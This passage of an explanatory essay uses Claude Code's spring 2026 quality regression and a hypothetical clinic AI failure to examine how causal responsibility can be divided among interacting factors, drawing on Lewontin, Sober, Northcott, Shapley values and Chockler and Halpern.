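Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 had three causes that overlapped only in part. From the dates Anthropic published, it is possible to work out which combinations users met:

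| Dates in 2026 | Lower reasoning effort | Bug that discarded reasoning | Short-answer instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | yes | no | no |
| 26 March–6 April | yes | yes | no |
| 7–9 April | no | yes | no |
| 10–15 April | no | no | no |
| 16–19 April | no | no | yes |

Users encountered five of the eight combinations of the three changes, but never all three changes at once. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an investigator could compare idle and continuous sessions before and after 7 April. This would cover all four combinations of the bug and the lower effort setting. The comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who leave a session for an hour may be doing different work, and some users chose their own effort setting. Anthropic didn't report such a comparison.

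Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments got in the way. One changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other was the display change, which masked the bug even when engineers tested the public version. As a result, the bug rarely appeared under the conditions they were testing. A two-by-two design would have included tests with the display change both on and off, but the engineers would first have had to suspect that the display mattered.

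Anthropic traced the 3% drop to the short-answer instruction by testing the system prompt line by line. This kind of test can find a line that does harm in combination with the rest of the prompt, but it can't show which other lines contribute. It can also miss redundant lines, because if two instructions each make the model too brief, deleting only one may change nothing.

This prompt may have contained redundant requests for brevity. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic withdrew the instruction, a Reddit user found other wording in the prompt that still asked for short and concise answers, and got better results by counteracting it. This is one user's account, without a controlled test. Removing the requests one at a time and then all together would show whether they were redundant.

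Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing lines individually. Evaluating each model should show when a line hurts one model but not another. To reliably find two lines that do the same damage, engineers would also need to remove lines in groups.

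## Decide whether responsibility can be divided at all

The clinic's engineers now have all eight failure rates, and they know that 20 of the 38 extra points appear only when the model, the data and the context are all new. Their manager may still want to know what percentage of the failure was due to the model. More tests won't help if no such percentage exists. Philosophers, biologists and historians have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether causal responsibility, as distinct from blame, can be divided in this way.

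### Causes whose effects add up

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described causes that together produce the sum of what each would have produced alone. He called this the composition of causes, after the way forces combine in mechanics. One of his examples is a reservoir that a stream fills while a drain empties it. If the flows match, the water level doesn't change, but both the stream and the drain have had their full effect. The level is the same as if the drain had run alone for half an hour, and then the stream alone for another half hour.

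Responsibility is easy to divide when effects simply add. If a stream adds 100 litres to a reservoir and a drain removes 60, the reservoir gains 40, and it is clear how much each contributed. Mill contrasted this with chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water, whose properties are nothing like those of either gas, so nobody could predict them by adding up what the gases do separately.

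Very little of the clinic's failure is like the reservoir. From the factors' separate effects, we would expect a rise of 4 points, but the actual rise is 38. The remaining 34 points may be impossible to divide among the factors, or dividing them may just take a better method.

### Bricks, mortar and variance

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that responsibility cannot always be divided among causes. When two bricklayers build a wall, we can count the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to divide a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

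Biologists had responded to this problem by asking a different question: how much of the *variation* in height goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment? The standard technique, analysis of variance, splits each individual's distance from the average:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

- Y is the individual's height and μ is the population's average.
- G is the average height of everyone with the same genes.
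- E is the average height of everyone in the same environment.
- GE is the interaction, the part of the average for that combination of genes and environment that the two separate terms don't explain.
- e is everything else, such as measurement error.

The equation always balances because GE and e include whatever is left over. Lewontin objected that the averages depend on who is in the population. He drew reaction curves, which show how organisms with particular genes respond to a condition such as temperature. Suppose the curves for two strains cross, so that strain 1 does better in the cold and strain 2 in the heat. Over the whole range of temperatures, neither strain is better on average. But if most of the population lives in the cold, strain 1 will look consistently better, and the analysis will show a strong effect of genes with hardly any interaction.

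It is also tempting to assume that if everyone had the same environment, the variance due to environment would disappear and the total would fall. Lewontin showed that the total can rise instead. The clinic's numbers can illustrate this. Imagine 1,000 clinics that all use the new data. Half have each model, and 10% of each half have the new context. Their failure rates (%) are:

| | Old context (90% of clinics) | New context (10% of clinics) |
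|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 3 | 6 |
| **New model** | 10 | 40 |

The variance of these rates (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 64. If every clinic adopts the new context, the context no longer varies, but the variance rises to 289 because the two models differ much more in the new context. If every clinic returns to the old context, the variance falls to about 12. Predicting whether the variance will rise or fall requires the failure rates themselves, not just the original split of the variance.

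Lewontin was responding partly to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued from the high heritability of IQ that genes must explain the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. Heritability is the proportion of a trait's variance associated with genes. Lewontin replied that a trait can be completely heritable today and still change completely when the environment changes. He also pointed out that genes affect skin colour, which can lead to discrimination in hiring and so to lower income. Under the equation, that effect would count as heritability of "economic success".

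He allowed one exception, for parallel reaction curves, because each factor then has the same effect whatever the state of the other, and the analysis does describe how the causes work. But he had little evidence that real organisms behave this way. In data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, a few strains did poorly at every temperature, but most responded differently from one another, and many of the curves crossed.

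Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, makes a further complaint, that the technique can mislead someone who already has the complete table. A farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and can afford to replace only one of them. Her yields would be:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old strain** | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **New strain** | 8 | 2 | 5 |
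| **Average** | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A grower who can afford only one improvement should buy the new strain, which raises her yield from 4 to 8, whereas the new greenhouse would raise it only to 6. But analysis of variance gives the strain no main effect and ranks the greenhouse as the stronger cause, because the two strains have the same average yield across the two greenhouses. The new strain's average is lowered by its yield of 2 in the new greenhouse, a combination she can't afford.

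Northcott concludes that the technique would advise her to buy the new greenhouse. He overstates the problem, because the average yield is lower with the new greenhouse than with the old one. A full analysis would also attribute 16 of the 20 units of squared variation to the interaction, so a careful reader should know not to rely on the averages. He is right, though, that the averages include a combination irrelevant to her decision.

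### Contribution and difference

Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), asked why physicists can divide responsibility between two causes when biologists apparently can't. In his example, a particle gets 3 units of acceleration from gravity and 2 from electricity. Each force has its own component in the total, which a physicist can calculate while the other force is acting. But suppose Jane is 170 centimetres tall. Her genes and her environment produced every centimetre together, so neither has a component of its own.

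Sober distinguished how much a cause *contributed* from how much *difference* it made. The two can differ even in physics. In his example with a third force, electricity contributes 2 units but makes no difference if another force would have replaced it. With Jane's height, there are no separate contributions to measure. We can still ask how much shorter she would have been with a different diet or different genes, but the answer depends on which other diet or genes we compare.

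Northcott adapts Sober's example of corn plants to show how much this matters. The heights, in centimetres, are:

| | SuperGro fertiliser | FastGro fertiliser | Green fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expensive strain** | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| **Normal strain** | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| **Cheap strain** | 135 | 105 | 75 |

Changing the fertiliser can alter a plant's height by 60 centimetres, and changing the strain by only 10, so environment matters far more than genes in this population. With three nearly identical fertilisers and three very different strains, genes would matter more. As Sober put it, "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be". The 145-centimetre plant could appear in both populations, with the same genes and fertiliser, and grow in exactly the same way, even though the relative importance of genes and environment differs between them.

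Even for one field, which factor is stronger can depend on the alternatives on offer. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance), Northcott (2008) imagines a farmer who can afford either a better mix of fertilisers or a better mix of breeds. Depending on what is for sale, the fertilisers would add 3 or 7.5 units to the average height, and the breeds 2.5 or 5.

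Jane's case would be more like the particle's if, as Sober imagined, genes and environment each supplied "height particles" that added up to a person's height. If her genes had supplied 100 centimetres' worth and her environment 70, those would be their shares of her height. He conjectured that causes need a common currency of this kind before anyone can say how much each contributed.

Lewontin's exception suggests that responsibility can be divided if the effects add up. Sober argued that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for dividing responsibility. The corn table shows why it isn't sufficient. A better fertiliser adds the same height whatever the strain, so the effects are additive. But nobody can say how many of the tallest plant's 145 centimetres came from its genes, because there would be no plant without genes, or without soil and water.

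Responsibility can be divided between causes even when their effects don't add up. Suppose two bricklayers each lay 100 bricks a day when they work alone. When they work side by side they compete, and one lays 140 while the other lays 120. Together they lay 260 bricks instead of 200, but we can still count how many each man laid.

Additivity does let us divide a *difference* between two cases. The tallest plant in the table is 70 centimetres taller than the shortest, with 60 of those centimetres coming from the fertiliser and 10 from the strain. A failure investigation usually divides a difference too, such as the clinic's rise from 2% to 40%. If the clinic's factors had not interacted, the engineers could have divided that rise without an equivalent of height particles.

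### Is a common currency necessary?

Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, rejects Sober's conjecture and offers two examples. In one, lightning strikes a pool of chemicals on the early Earth from two clouds at once. The bolt from the larger cloud has more energy, but neither bolt could have started a reaction alone, and together they start one. We can measure both bolts in the same unit, but because the reaction either happens or doesn't, the larger bolt is no more a cause of it than the smaller one.

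In the other, a man calls his small dog across a heath just as a huge gust of wind blows it towards him. The call and the gust have no common unit, but we can still compare how far the dog moves with and without the call, and with and without the wind.

Northcott concludes that whether responsibility can be divided depends on the causes being *separable*, meaning that at least one of them could have produced some of the effect without the other. The call and the wind are separable, but genes and environment are not.

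The lightning example doesn't contradict Sober, who held only that a common currency is necessary. The dog is a better counterexample, but Sober could reasonably reply that the dog walked some of the distance and the wind blew it the rest, so the two contributions share a currency, metres. Northcott anticipates a similar reply and answers that any two causes of the same effect would then share a currency, so the requirement would exclude nothing. But it would still exclude Jane's case, because although her height is also a length, no centimetre of it came from her genes alone. A fair version of Sober's condition is therefore that the effect must divide into parts that different causes produced.

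Separability is a weaker condition. The clinic's factors pass Northcott's test because each raises the failure rate by 1 or 2 points when added alone. We can therefore compare their strengths, which can differ, but 34 of the 38 points depend on combinations.

### Hitler's rise to power

Many people believe that interacting causes have no individual degree of responsibility at all. Northcott replies with an example from Germany in the 1920s and 1930s, in which mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread antisemitism together made a Nazi government likely. He chooses the probabilities only to illustrate the arithmetic:

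| Causes present | Probability of a Nazi government |
|---|---|
| all three | 0.8 |
| charisma and antisemitism | 0.1 |
| unemployment and antisemitism | 0.2 |
| unemployment and charisma | 0.3 |
| any one alone | 0.05 |

Northcott's formula measures a cause's strength by comparing the effect with and without that cause while holding the background fixed. This gives unemployment a strength of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, charisma 0.6 and antisemitism 0.5. On these figures, unemployment was the most important of the three, although it would have achieved little alone. Northcott therefore thinks interaction is no special obstacle to comparing the strengths of causes.

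The strengths sum to 1.8, but a probability can't exceed 1. Northcott says we should expect this when causes interact. In his 2006 article, he concludes that two causes that each have full strength needn't get half each. The tallest corn plant's genes have a strength of 145 centimetres compared with no genes at all. Its environment has the same strength, and so do the two together. He sees no paradox because no strength is greater than the total effect.

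That defence works for a plant, which can't be shorter than zero, but not always for a rise in failures. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of coding agents, restoring either the old model or the old harness would have cut failures by more than they had risen. An investigator should report the strength of the combination separately, because it doesn't limit the strengths of the individual causes.

Converting strengths into percentages doesn't help either. Northcott's article on ANOVA gives a relative version of his formula, which divides a cause's strength by the actual level of the effect. For the German example, this gives 87.5% for unemployment, 75% for charisma and 62.5% for antisemitism, or 225% in total. Each figure correctly measures the proportion by which the probability would fall without that cause, but the figures aren't portions of one whole.

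### Does the order matter?

The philosopher Stephen Turner objected that the order in which historians remove the causes determines how strong they look, and that the order is arbitrary. Northcott reports the objection and applies it to Germany. His probabilities give these results:

| Order of removal | Drop from unemployment | Drop from antisemitism |
|---|---|---|
| unemployment, then antisemitism | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
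| antisemitism, then unemployment | 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

The clinic's engineers found the same thing when they restored factors in sequence. Northcott answers that a cause has many strengths, one for each set of background conditions. Unemployment has a strength of 0.7 when both of the other causes are present and 0.25 when only charisma is present. The same goes for antisemitism, so the method doesn't have to put either first.

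This is a good answer to the charge that causal strengths are arbitrary. Two historians who give unemployment strengths of 0.7 and 0.25 may both be right, provided they state what else was present. But Turner's objection still applies to anyone who wants shares. A share requires one number for unemployment, and nothing in the table determines whether that number should be 0.7, 0.25 or some average. Although Northcott writes of "apportioning explanatory responsibility", his method measures how much depends on each cause in a given context, without dividing responsibility among the causes.

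### Waterloo

A share can also look obvious when the causes come in countable units. At Waterloo in 1815, a British army fought Napoleon's army to a standstill before the Prussians arrived. Many people would say that the British contributed more because they had more soldiers. Northcott assumes that neither army could have won alone and sets the effect at 1 if Napoleon loses and 0 if he doesn't:

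- Strength of the British: 1 − 0 = 1
- Strength of the Prussians: 1 − 0 = 1

The two armies are equal causes, and would still be if the British had had ten times as many men. Numbers matter for other effects. For example, the larger army would probably have been the stronger cause of the number of French deaths.

The armies and the lightning bolts have the same causal structure, but Northcott gives each army a strength of 1 and each bolt, taken individually, a strength of 0. The strengths differ because the backgrounds differ. Removing one of the two armies changes the result completely, while adding one bolt to a calm sky changes nothing. The two causes are equally strong in each case, but that doesn't mean each deserves half the credit, since the British without the Prussians would not have achieved half the victory.

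### Ranking causes without dividing them

Historians may not need to assign shares of responsibility, since most of them only want to claim that one cause mattered more than another. The philosopher Raymond Martin (1982) complained that people who call such rankings subjective seldom explain what they mean. They might mean that the rankings have no factual content, or only that historians defend them badly.

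Martin later proposed a test, which Northcott sets out. Suppose A and B are both causes of an outcome. A is more important if it meets two conditions:

1. A was necessary for the outcome, or B was not.
2. Without B, events would have turned out closer to the actual outcome than they would have without A.

Northcott rejects the necessity condition because an unnecessary cause can raise a probability much more than a necessary one. The closeness condition is more useful. In the clinic, the failure rate falls from the actual 40% to 12% without the new data, 10% without the new context and 6% without the new model, so by this condition the data matters least and the model most. Martin's full test gives the same ranking, because no factor was strictly necessary for the assistant to fail sometimes.

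This ranking is enough to decide which factor to revert first if all three are equally easy to revert, but it still depends on the baseline. If the engineers compare the new context with the common template, which fails 36% of the time, the context falls from second place to last.

Historians can also rank causes by how unusual they were. Wikipedia quotes the historian John Gaddis, who gives more weight to President Truman's order to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima than to the Army Air Force's decision to carry it out. Gaddis distinguishes between routine and distinctive causal links, and soldiers normally obey orders. If the bombing needed both the order and the decision, they have equal strength by Northcott's formula, so Gaddis's ranking doesn't reflect how much depended on each. Hart and Honoré make a similar point about oxygen and the dropped cigarette.

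The historian David Hackett Fischer warned against what he called the fallacy of the mechanistic cause. History News Network's *The Fallacy of the Mechanistic Cause* quotes his complaint that historians break a set of interacting causes into parts and assess the influence of each as if it were independent of the rest. The post also argues that the atomic bombings were unnecessary because the Soviet Union's entry into the war supplied the final shock that led Japan to surrender in 1945. That doesn't follow, since the last cause may have been decisive only because of what the earlier ones had already done. Northcott's strengths avoid the fallacy as long as people report them with their background conditions, but a claim like "The model was 89% of the problem" commits it.

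### Causes that make no difference

So far the strengths have added up to too much. In cases of overdetermination, they can add up to nothing.

Northcott's 2006 article takes an example from Sober. Sherlock Holmes shoots his enemy Moriarty dead. Watson also has a revolver and would have fired if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot obviously caused the death, but Moriarty would have died anyway. The strength of the shot depends on what Watson does in the comparison:

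- If Watson still doesn't fire, Moriarty lives, and the strength is 1 − 0 = 1.
- If Watson fires instead, Moriarty dies, and the strength is 1 − 1 = 0.

Northcott argues that both intuitions are right because they answer different questions. He concedes in a footnote that the answer of 1 depends on holding Watson's inaction fixed. On David Lewis's approach, we would normally assume that Watson would have fired if Holmes hadn't. The clinic's engineers faced the same choice about what to hold fixed when the assistant searched the web in place of the missing records.

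Philosophers call this case *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before the other can. When both causes act, it is harder to find a strength of 1 for either one. Suppose two rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The window still breaks if one rock is taken away, so each rock has a strength of 0, while the two together have a strength of 1. Holding the actual situation fixed doesn't help, because the other rock is part of that situation.

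Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that each throw is still a cause of the broken window. If he is right, a real cause can have no strength at all. The opposing view, that only the pair of throws is a cause, makes responsibility awkward to assign, because each thrower could point to the other and claim to have caused nothing.

Turner raised the decision to bomb Hiroshima as a historical example. Northcott answers that each of the causes probably has low strength, which follows from his formula. But if Truman had three reasons, each enough on its own to persuade him, each would have a strength of 0, and it would be absurd to conclude that he acted for no reason.

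Some philosophers take such cases as a sign that causation isn't only about making a difference. Ned Hall, in *2 concepts of causation*, distinguishes two kinds of causation: dependence of an effect on its cause, and production, in which one event brings about another through a connected chain. Both rocks produce the break, though the break depends on neither. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further and doubts that there is a single causal relation for philosophers to analyse.

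The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a way to recognise such causes without measuring a difference. He held that a cause is usually a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough for the effect, even if other sets would also have been enough. Either rock, together with an unprotected window, is enough for the break, and each rock is a necessary part of its own set. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, defends this as the best treatment of pre-emption, although he thinks the account needs a dramatic revision to solve other problems.

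Mackie's approach suits the clinic whose new data and new instructions were each enough to raise the failure rate to 40%. Reverting either one alone changes nothing, but each belongs to a set of conditions that is enough for the failure, so an investigator can name both as causes. The test shows only whether each is a cause, so the investigator can't use it to work out each one's share of responsibility.

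### Do model, data and context have a common currency?

The parts of a neural network are more like the forces on Sober's particle than genes and environment are, because each attention head adds its own amount to the running total that determines the logits. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect is roughly a contribution in Sober's sense, and their total effect is the difference a part makes.

A head's output depends on weights shaped by both the original training and the fine-tuning, and on the instructions and records it is processing, so model, data and context don't each add a separate amount to the logits. Suppose a head raises the score of the adult dose because the record gives no age and the fine-tuning data favoured confident answers. Nothing in the amount the head adds identifies one part as coming from the data and another from the context. This case is much more like Jane's height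 than the two bricklayers.

An investigator could count other units. Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, so the final weights are the sum of the original weights and the changes. Training data and instructions both consist of tokens. But neither the size of the weight changes nor the number of tokens measures a cause's part in the failure, just as the number of soldiers didn't measure each army's part in the victory. A ten-word instruction can change more answers than a million words of training data. The same data would also have changed a different base model's weights differently.

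Failures themselves are a better candidate, because engineers can count them one by one. Suppose the clinic's test has 100 questions and the assistant always answers a given question the same way. Suppose also that a question which fails with some of the new factors still fails when the engineers add more, and that no question has two alternative sets of factors that would each be enough. The clinic's failure rates then sort the 40 failures in the new system like this:

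| What the failure needs | Questions |
|---|---|
| nothing new (the old system fails too) | 2 |
| the new model only | 2 |
| the new data only | 1 |
| the new context only | 1 |
| the new model and data | 5 |
| the new model and context | 7 |
| the new data and context | 2 |
| all three | 20 |

This divides the failures among combinations of factors, and the engineers can check its assumptions by comparing the answers to each question across all eight systems. But only four of the 38 new failures belong to a single factor. For each of the 20 failures in the last row, removing any one factor would have prevented the failure, and the test results are no reason to assign the model more of the responsibility than the data.

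The engineers could therefore report how much each factor matters in the failing system and how many failures need each combination. Their manager may still want a single percentage for each factor, perhaps because the clinic's contracts require three suppliers to split the cost of the failure. Then someone has to choose a rule for dividing the 34 shared failures and justify it on grounds other than the test results.

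## Divide the effect by a rule, and know what the rule assumes

If the clinic's three suppliers have to split the cost of the failure, someone must turn the eight failure rates into one number for each factor. Several rules can do this, and they give very different numbers from the same table.

### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists often report the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a particular exposure. They call it the *attributable fraction*. For a factor in the clinic, it is:

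(actual failure rate − rate with the old version of the factor) / actual failure rate

- Model: (40 − 6)/40 = 85%
- Data: (40 − 12)/40 = 70%
- Context: (40 − 10)/40 = 75%

These sum to 230%. (The 89% that an engineer could report for the model uses the same 34 points, but divides them by the rise of 38 points instead of the whole rate of 40.)

Epidemiologists accept such sums because they don't treat the fractions as shares. In Pearce and Greenland's illustrative table, 35 in every 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos get lung cancer. Without smoking the number would be 5, so removing smoking prevents 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Without asbestos it would be 10, so removing asbestos prevents 25 cases, or 71%. (Their article prints 61% by mistake.) The two fractions sum to 157% because 21 of the 35 cases needed both exposures and are counted in both fractions.

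A health department choosing between an asbestos ban and an anti-smoking campaign needs exactly these figures, and would go wrong only if it added them together. Once a ban has cut the number of cases from 35 to 10, ending smoking can prevent 9 more, not 30. The clinic's manager can likewise use the 85% to decide which factor to revert first, but can't charge the model's supplier for 85% of the damage and those responsible for the other two factors for 70% and 75%.

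### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide money that several players earned together. Each player's share is the amount they add when the players join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In the clinic, the players are the three factors and the "earnings" are the 38 extra points of failure.

The engineers already have the numbers they need because they restored the factors in all six orders. Restoring the old model produced a drop of 34, 34, 9, 2, 7 or 2 points, depending on the order. The average drop is 88/6, or 14.7 points, for the model, 67/6, or 11.2, for the data, and 73/6, or 12.2, for the context. Before rounding, the three averages sum to exactly 38.

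The general formula for the share of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of factors.
- S is any set of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The sum runs over all such sets.
- v(S) is the failure rate when only the factors in S are new.
- The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

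For the model, this gives (1/3 × 2) + (1/6 × 7) + (1/6 × 9) + (1/3 × 34) = 14.7.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the total effect.
- **Null player:** a factor that never changes the failure rate gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** a factor's share of two effects combined is the sum of its shares of each.
- **Symmetry:** two factors that would always add the same amount, whatever else is new, get equal shares.

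Most of the clinic's rise comes from combinations of factors, so it matters which of these axioms determines how to divide it. Additivity lets the engineers divide each part of the rise separately. For example, 5 points appear only when the model and data are both new. The null-player axiom rules out giving any of them to the context, and efficiency requires giving all 5 to the model and the data. Only symmetry determines how to split them between the two, giving each 2.5.

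| Part of the rise | M | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| single effects (4 points) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| M and D (5 points) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| M and C (7 points) | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| D and C (2 points) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three (20 points) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| **Share** | **14.7** | **11.2** | **12.2** |

So only the symmetry axiom determines how 34 of the 38 points are split. Without it, the engineers could give the context every point it shares with another factor, and give the model the 5 points it shares with the data. The model would then get 7 points, the data 1 and the context 30, and the other three axioms would still hold.

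Failure rates don't distinguish the factors within a combination, which is the usual defence of symmetry. This justifies treating the factors equally only when we know nothing else about them, and the people dividing a bill often know more. For example, one supplier may have skipped a check that the others carried out.

Symmetry also makes the shares depend on how the engineers list the factors. Suppose they count the new instructions and the new records as two factors, and find that the 20-point effect requires both. Each of the four factors now gets 5 points. The model's share falls from 6.7 to 5 and the context's two factors together get 10, although the assistant hasn't changed. A supplier who wants a smaller bill therefore has a reason to argue for counting everyone else's work as many separate factors.

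### Equal shares for opposite failures

Shapley values are the same for the two simpler clinics described earlier, one with joint necessity and the other with overdetermination. Where the failure needs both the new data and the new context, the data adds nothing if it comes first and 38 points if it comes last. Where either is enough, the data adds 38 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes last. The average is 19 points in both clinics, and the context gets the same.

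Yet restoring the old data fixes the failure in the clinic where both causes are needed and does nothing in the clinic where either cause alone is enough. A third clinic, where the data and context each add 19 points independently of the other, would also get shares of 19 and 19, but restoring the old data there would remove half the rise.

This is the main reason not to use Shapley values to choose a repair. In the original clinic, restoring the old model never lowers the failure rate by 14.7 points, whatever else has been restored. Northcott makes a related complaint about Braham and Van Hees's measure, which uses ideas from game theory to score a cause by, roughly, the proportion of possible routes to the outcome that include it. A simple difference describes the result of an intervention, but it is hard to say what a score like theirs describes.

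A component's Shapley value can have the opposite sign from its effect in the complete system. In Li and colleagues' tests of Claude Code, the meta prompt's safety rules raised the rate of unsafe actions by 14 points without the skills but lowered it by 8 points with them. The meta prompt's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, +3 points. Someone who deleted the rules because of this positive value would make the complete system less safe.

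### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a rule for a single outcome that either happened or didn't. A cause's degree of responsibility is:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the 6 would reverse the result, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, 5 other voters would have to switch before one more switch could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

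This rule does separate the two small clinics. The degrees below are for each failure that the update added:

| | Shapley value of each factor | Attributable fraction of each | Degree of responsibility of each | Failure rate after restoring one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint necessity** | 19 points | 95% | 1 | 2% |
| **Overdetermination** | 19 points | 0% | 1/2 | 40% |

The attributable fraction also separates them, but when failures are overdetermined, it gives 0% to each of two factors that together caused nearly every failure. A degree of 1/2 is more informative because it means the engineers must change two things. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in designing reliable systems. If every component has a degree of at most 1/3, the system can survive any two of them failing at once.

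When three factors are jointly necessary, each has a degree of 1, so the degrees aren't shares. The rule also deals with one outcome at a time, so it ignores how much each factor changes a failure rate. Engineers can average the degrees over many test questions, but in the original clinic this gives the attributable fraction again. If we assume, as before, that each question always gets the same answer and no question has alternative causes, the model has a degree of 1 for 34 of the 40 failures and 0 for the rest, which averages to 85%.

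The value of k also depends on which changes we let ourselves imagine. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy has perfect aim, so his rock would have broken the bottle otherwise. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may imagine that she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, but 1/2 if we rule that out because Billy never misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later refinement of the underlying definition of a cause that takes into account what is normal.

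Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that his shot would kill. They note that what someone should have known may matter more in court. A doctor who gives a drug without checking for a well-documented danger may have no blame given what he believed, but a lot given what he should have believed.

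### Smoking, asbestos and four ways to split the responsibility

Doctors and courts can't rerun a patient's life without one of the exposures. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, worked out how far population data can take them. Their example is a smoker who worked with asbestos and now has lung cancer. A Norwegian study from 1986 supplies the risks:

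| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| **Smokers** | 0.95% | 4.51% |

They define a person's *causal type* by what would have happened to that person under each of the four combinations of exposures. Then they choose a rule for splitting responsibility within each type. Their simplest rule gives responsibility only to exposures that play an active part, and splits it equally if both do:

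| Type | When this person gets cancer | Smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| synergistic | only with both exposures | 50% | 50% |
| parallel | with either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| smoking-only | whenever they smoke | 100% | 0% |
| asbestos-only | whenever they are exposed to asbestos | 0% | 100% |
| doomed | in any case | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows the worker's type. Luo and colleagues therefore average the shares over the types, weighting each type by its probability given that the worker had both exposures and got cancer. For smoking, the average comes to:

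(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77%

Asbestos gets 45.57%. The remaining 2.66% goes to background causes, because that proportion of such workers would have got cancer anyway. Smoking's share is its Shapley value, 2.335 percentage points, divided by the risk with both exposures. The attributable fractions would have been 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. One is *no confounding*, meaning that people with different exposures don't differ in other ways that affect their risk, or that the researchers have adjusted for those differences. The other is *monotonicity*, meaning that neither exposure ever protects anyone from cancer.

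Even with both assumptions, the data don't determine how common each type is. Between 66.74% and 78.94% of these workers are synergistic, and between 0% and 12.20% are parallel. The formula still gives an exact answer because the uncertainty cancels out. For the four risks to stay the same, each additional synergistic worker must be matched by one more parallel worker, one fewer smoking-only worker and one fewer asbestos-only worker. Each added worker counts half toward smoking and half toward asbestos, and each lost worker counted fully toward one of them, so the totals don't change.

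The shares are exact because the rule splits the effect the same way whether the causes were all needed together or each was sufficient alone. This is convenient for a court with limited data, but it makes the shares useless for choosing a repair.

Luo and colleagues show that any rule gives an exact answer if it is balanced. For each exposure, the shares it gets in the synergistic and parallel types must sum to the same amount as its shares in the smoking-only and asbestos-only types. Other rules give a range. They tried four:

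| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| active causes only, split equally | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| balanced, with more for the patient's own vulnerability | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| stricter on smoking | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| stricter on the workplace | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

Changing the rule moves smoking's share by up to 30 percentage points, while not knowing the workers' types changes it by little more than 1. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to lawyers and other experts, and courts sometimes depart from the numbers. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), exposure at work had raised a claimant's risk of mesothelioma by about 18%, short of the doubling that a common legal test requires. The UK Supreme Court still held the workplace exposure fully responsible because it had materially increased the risk.

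Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for asbestos but doubtful for AI, because a new model usually answers some questions better than the old one. But engineers can ask the same question under every combination, so they can observe the types that Luo and colleagues have to average over.

### When one factor helps to produce another

All of these calculations assume that an engineer could set each factor independently. Suppose instead that a trial version of the clinic's new model wrote the answers that users approved, so choosing the new model also brought in the new data. Ordinary Shapley values don't account for this dependence. They give orders in which the data changes before the model that produced it the same weight as orders in which the model changes first.

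*Asymmetric* Shapley values can leave those orders out. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) gives the definition: assign every order a weight, make the weights sum to 1, and take the weighted average of what the factor adds. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. For root-cause analysis, a common choice is to use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. With the model before the data, three orders remain:

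| Order in which factors become new | Added by M | Added by D | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, C | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| M, C, D | 2 | 28 | 8 |
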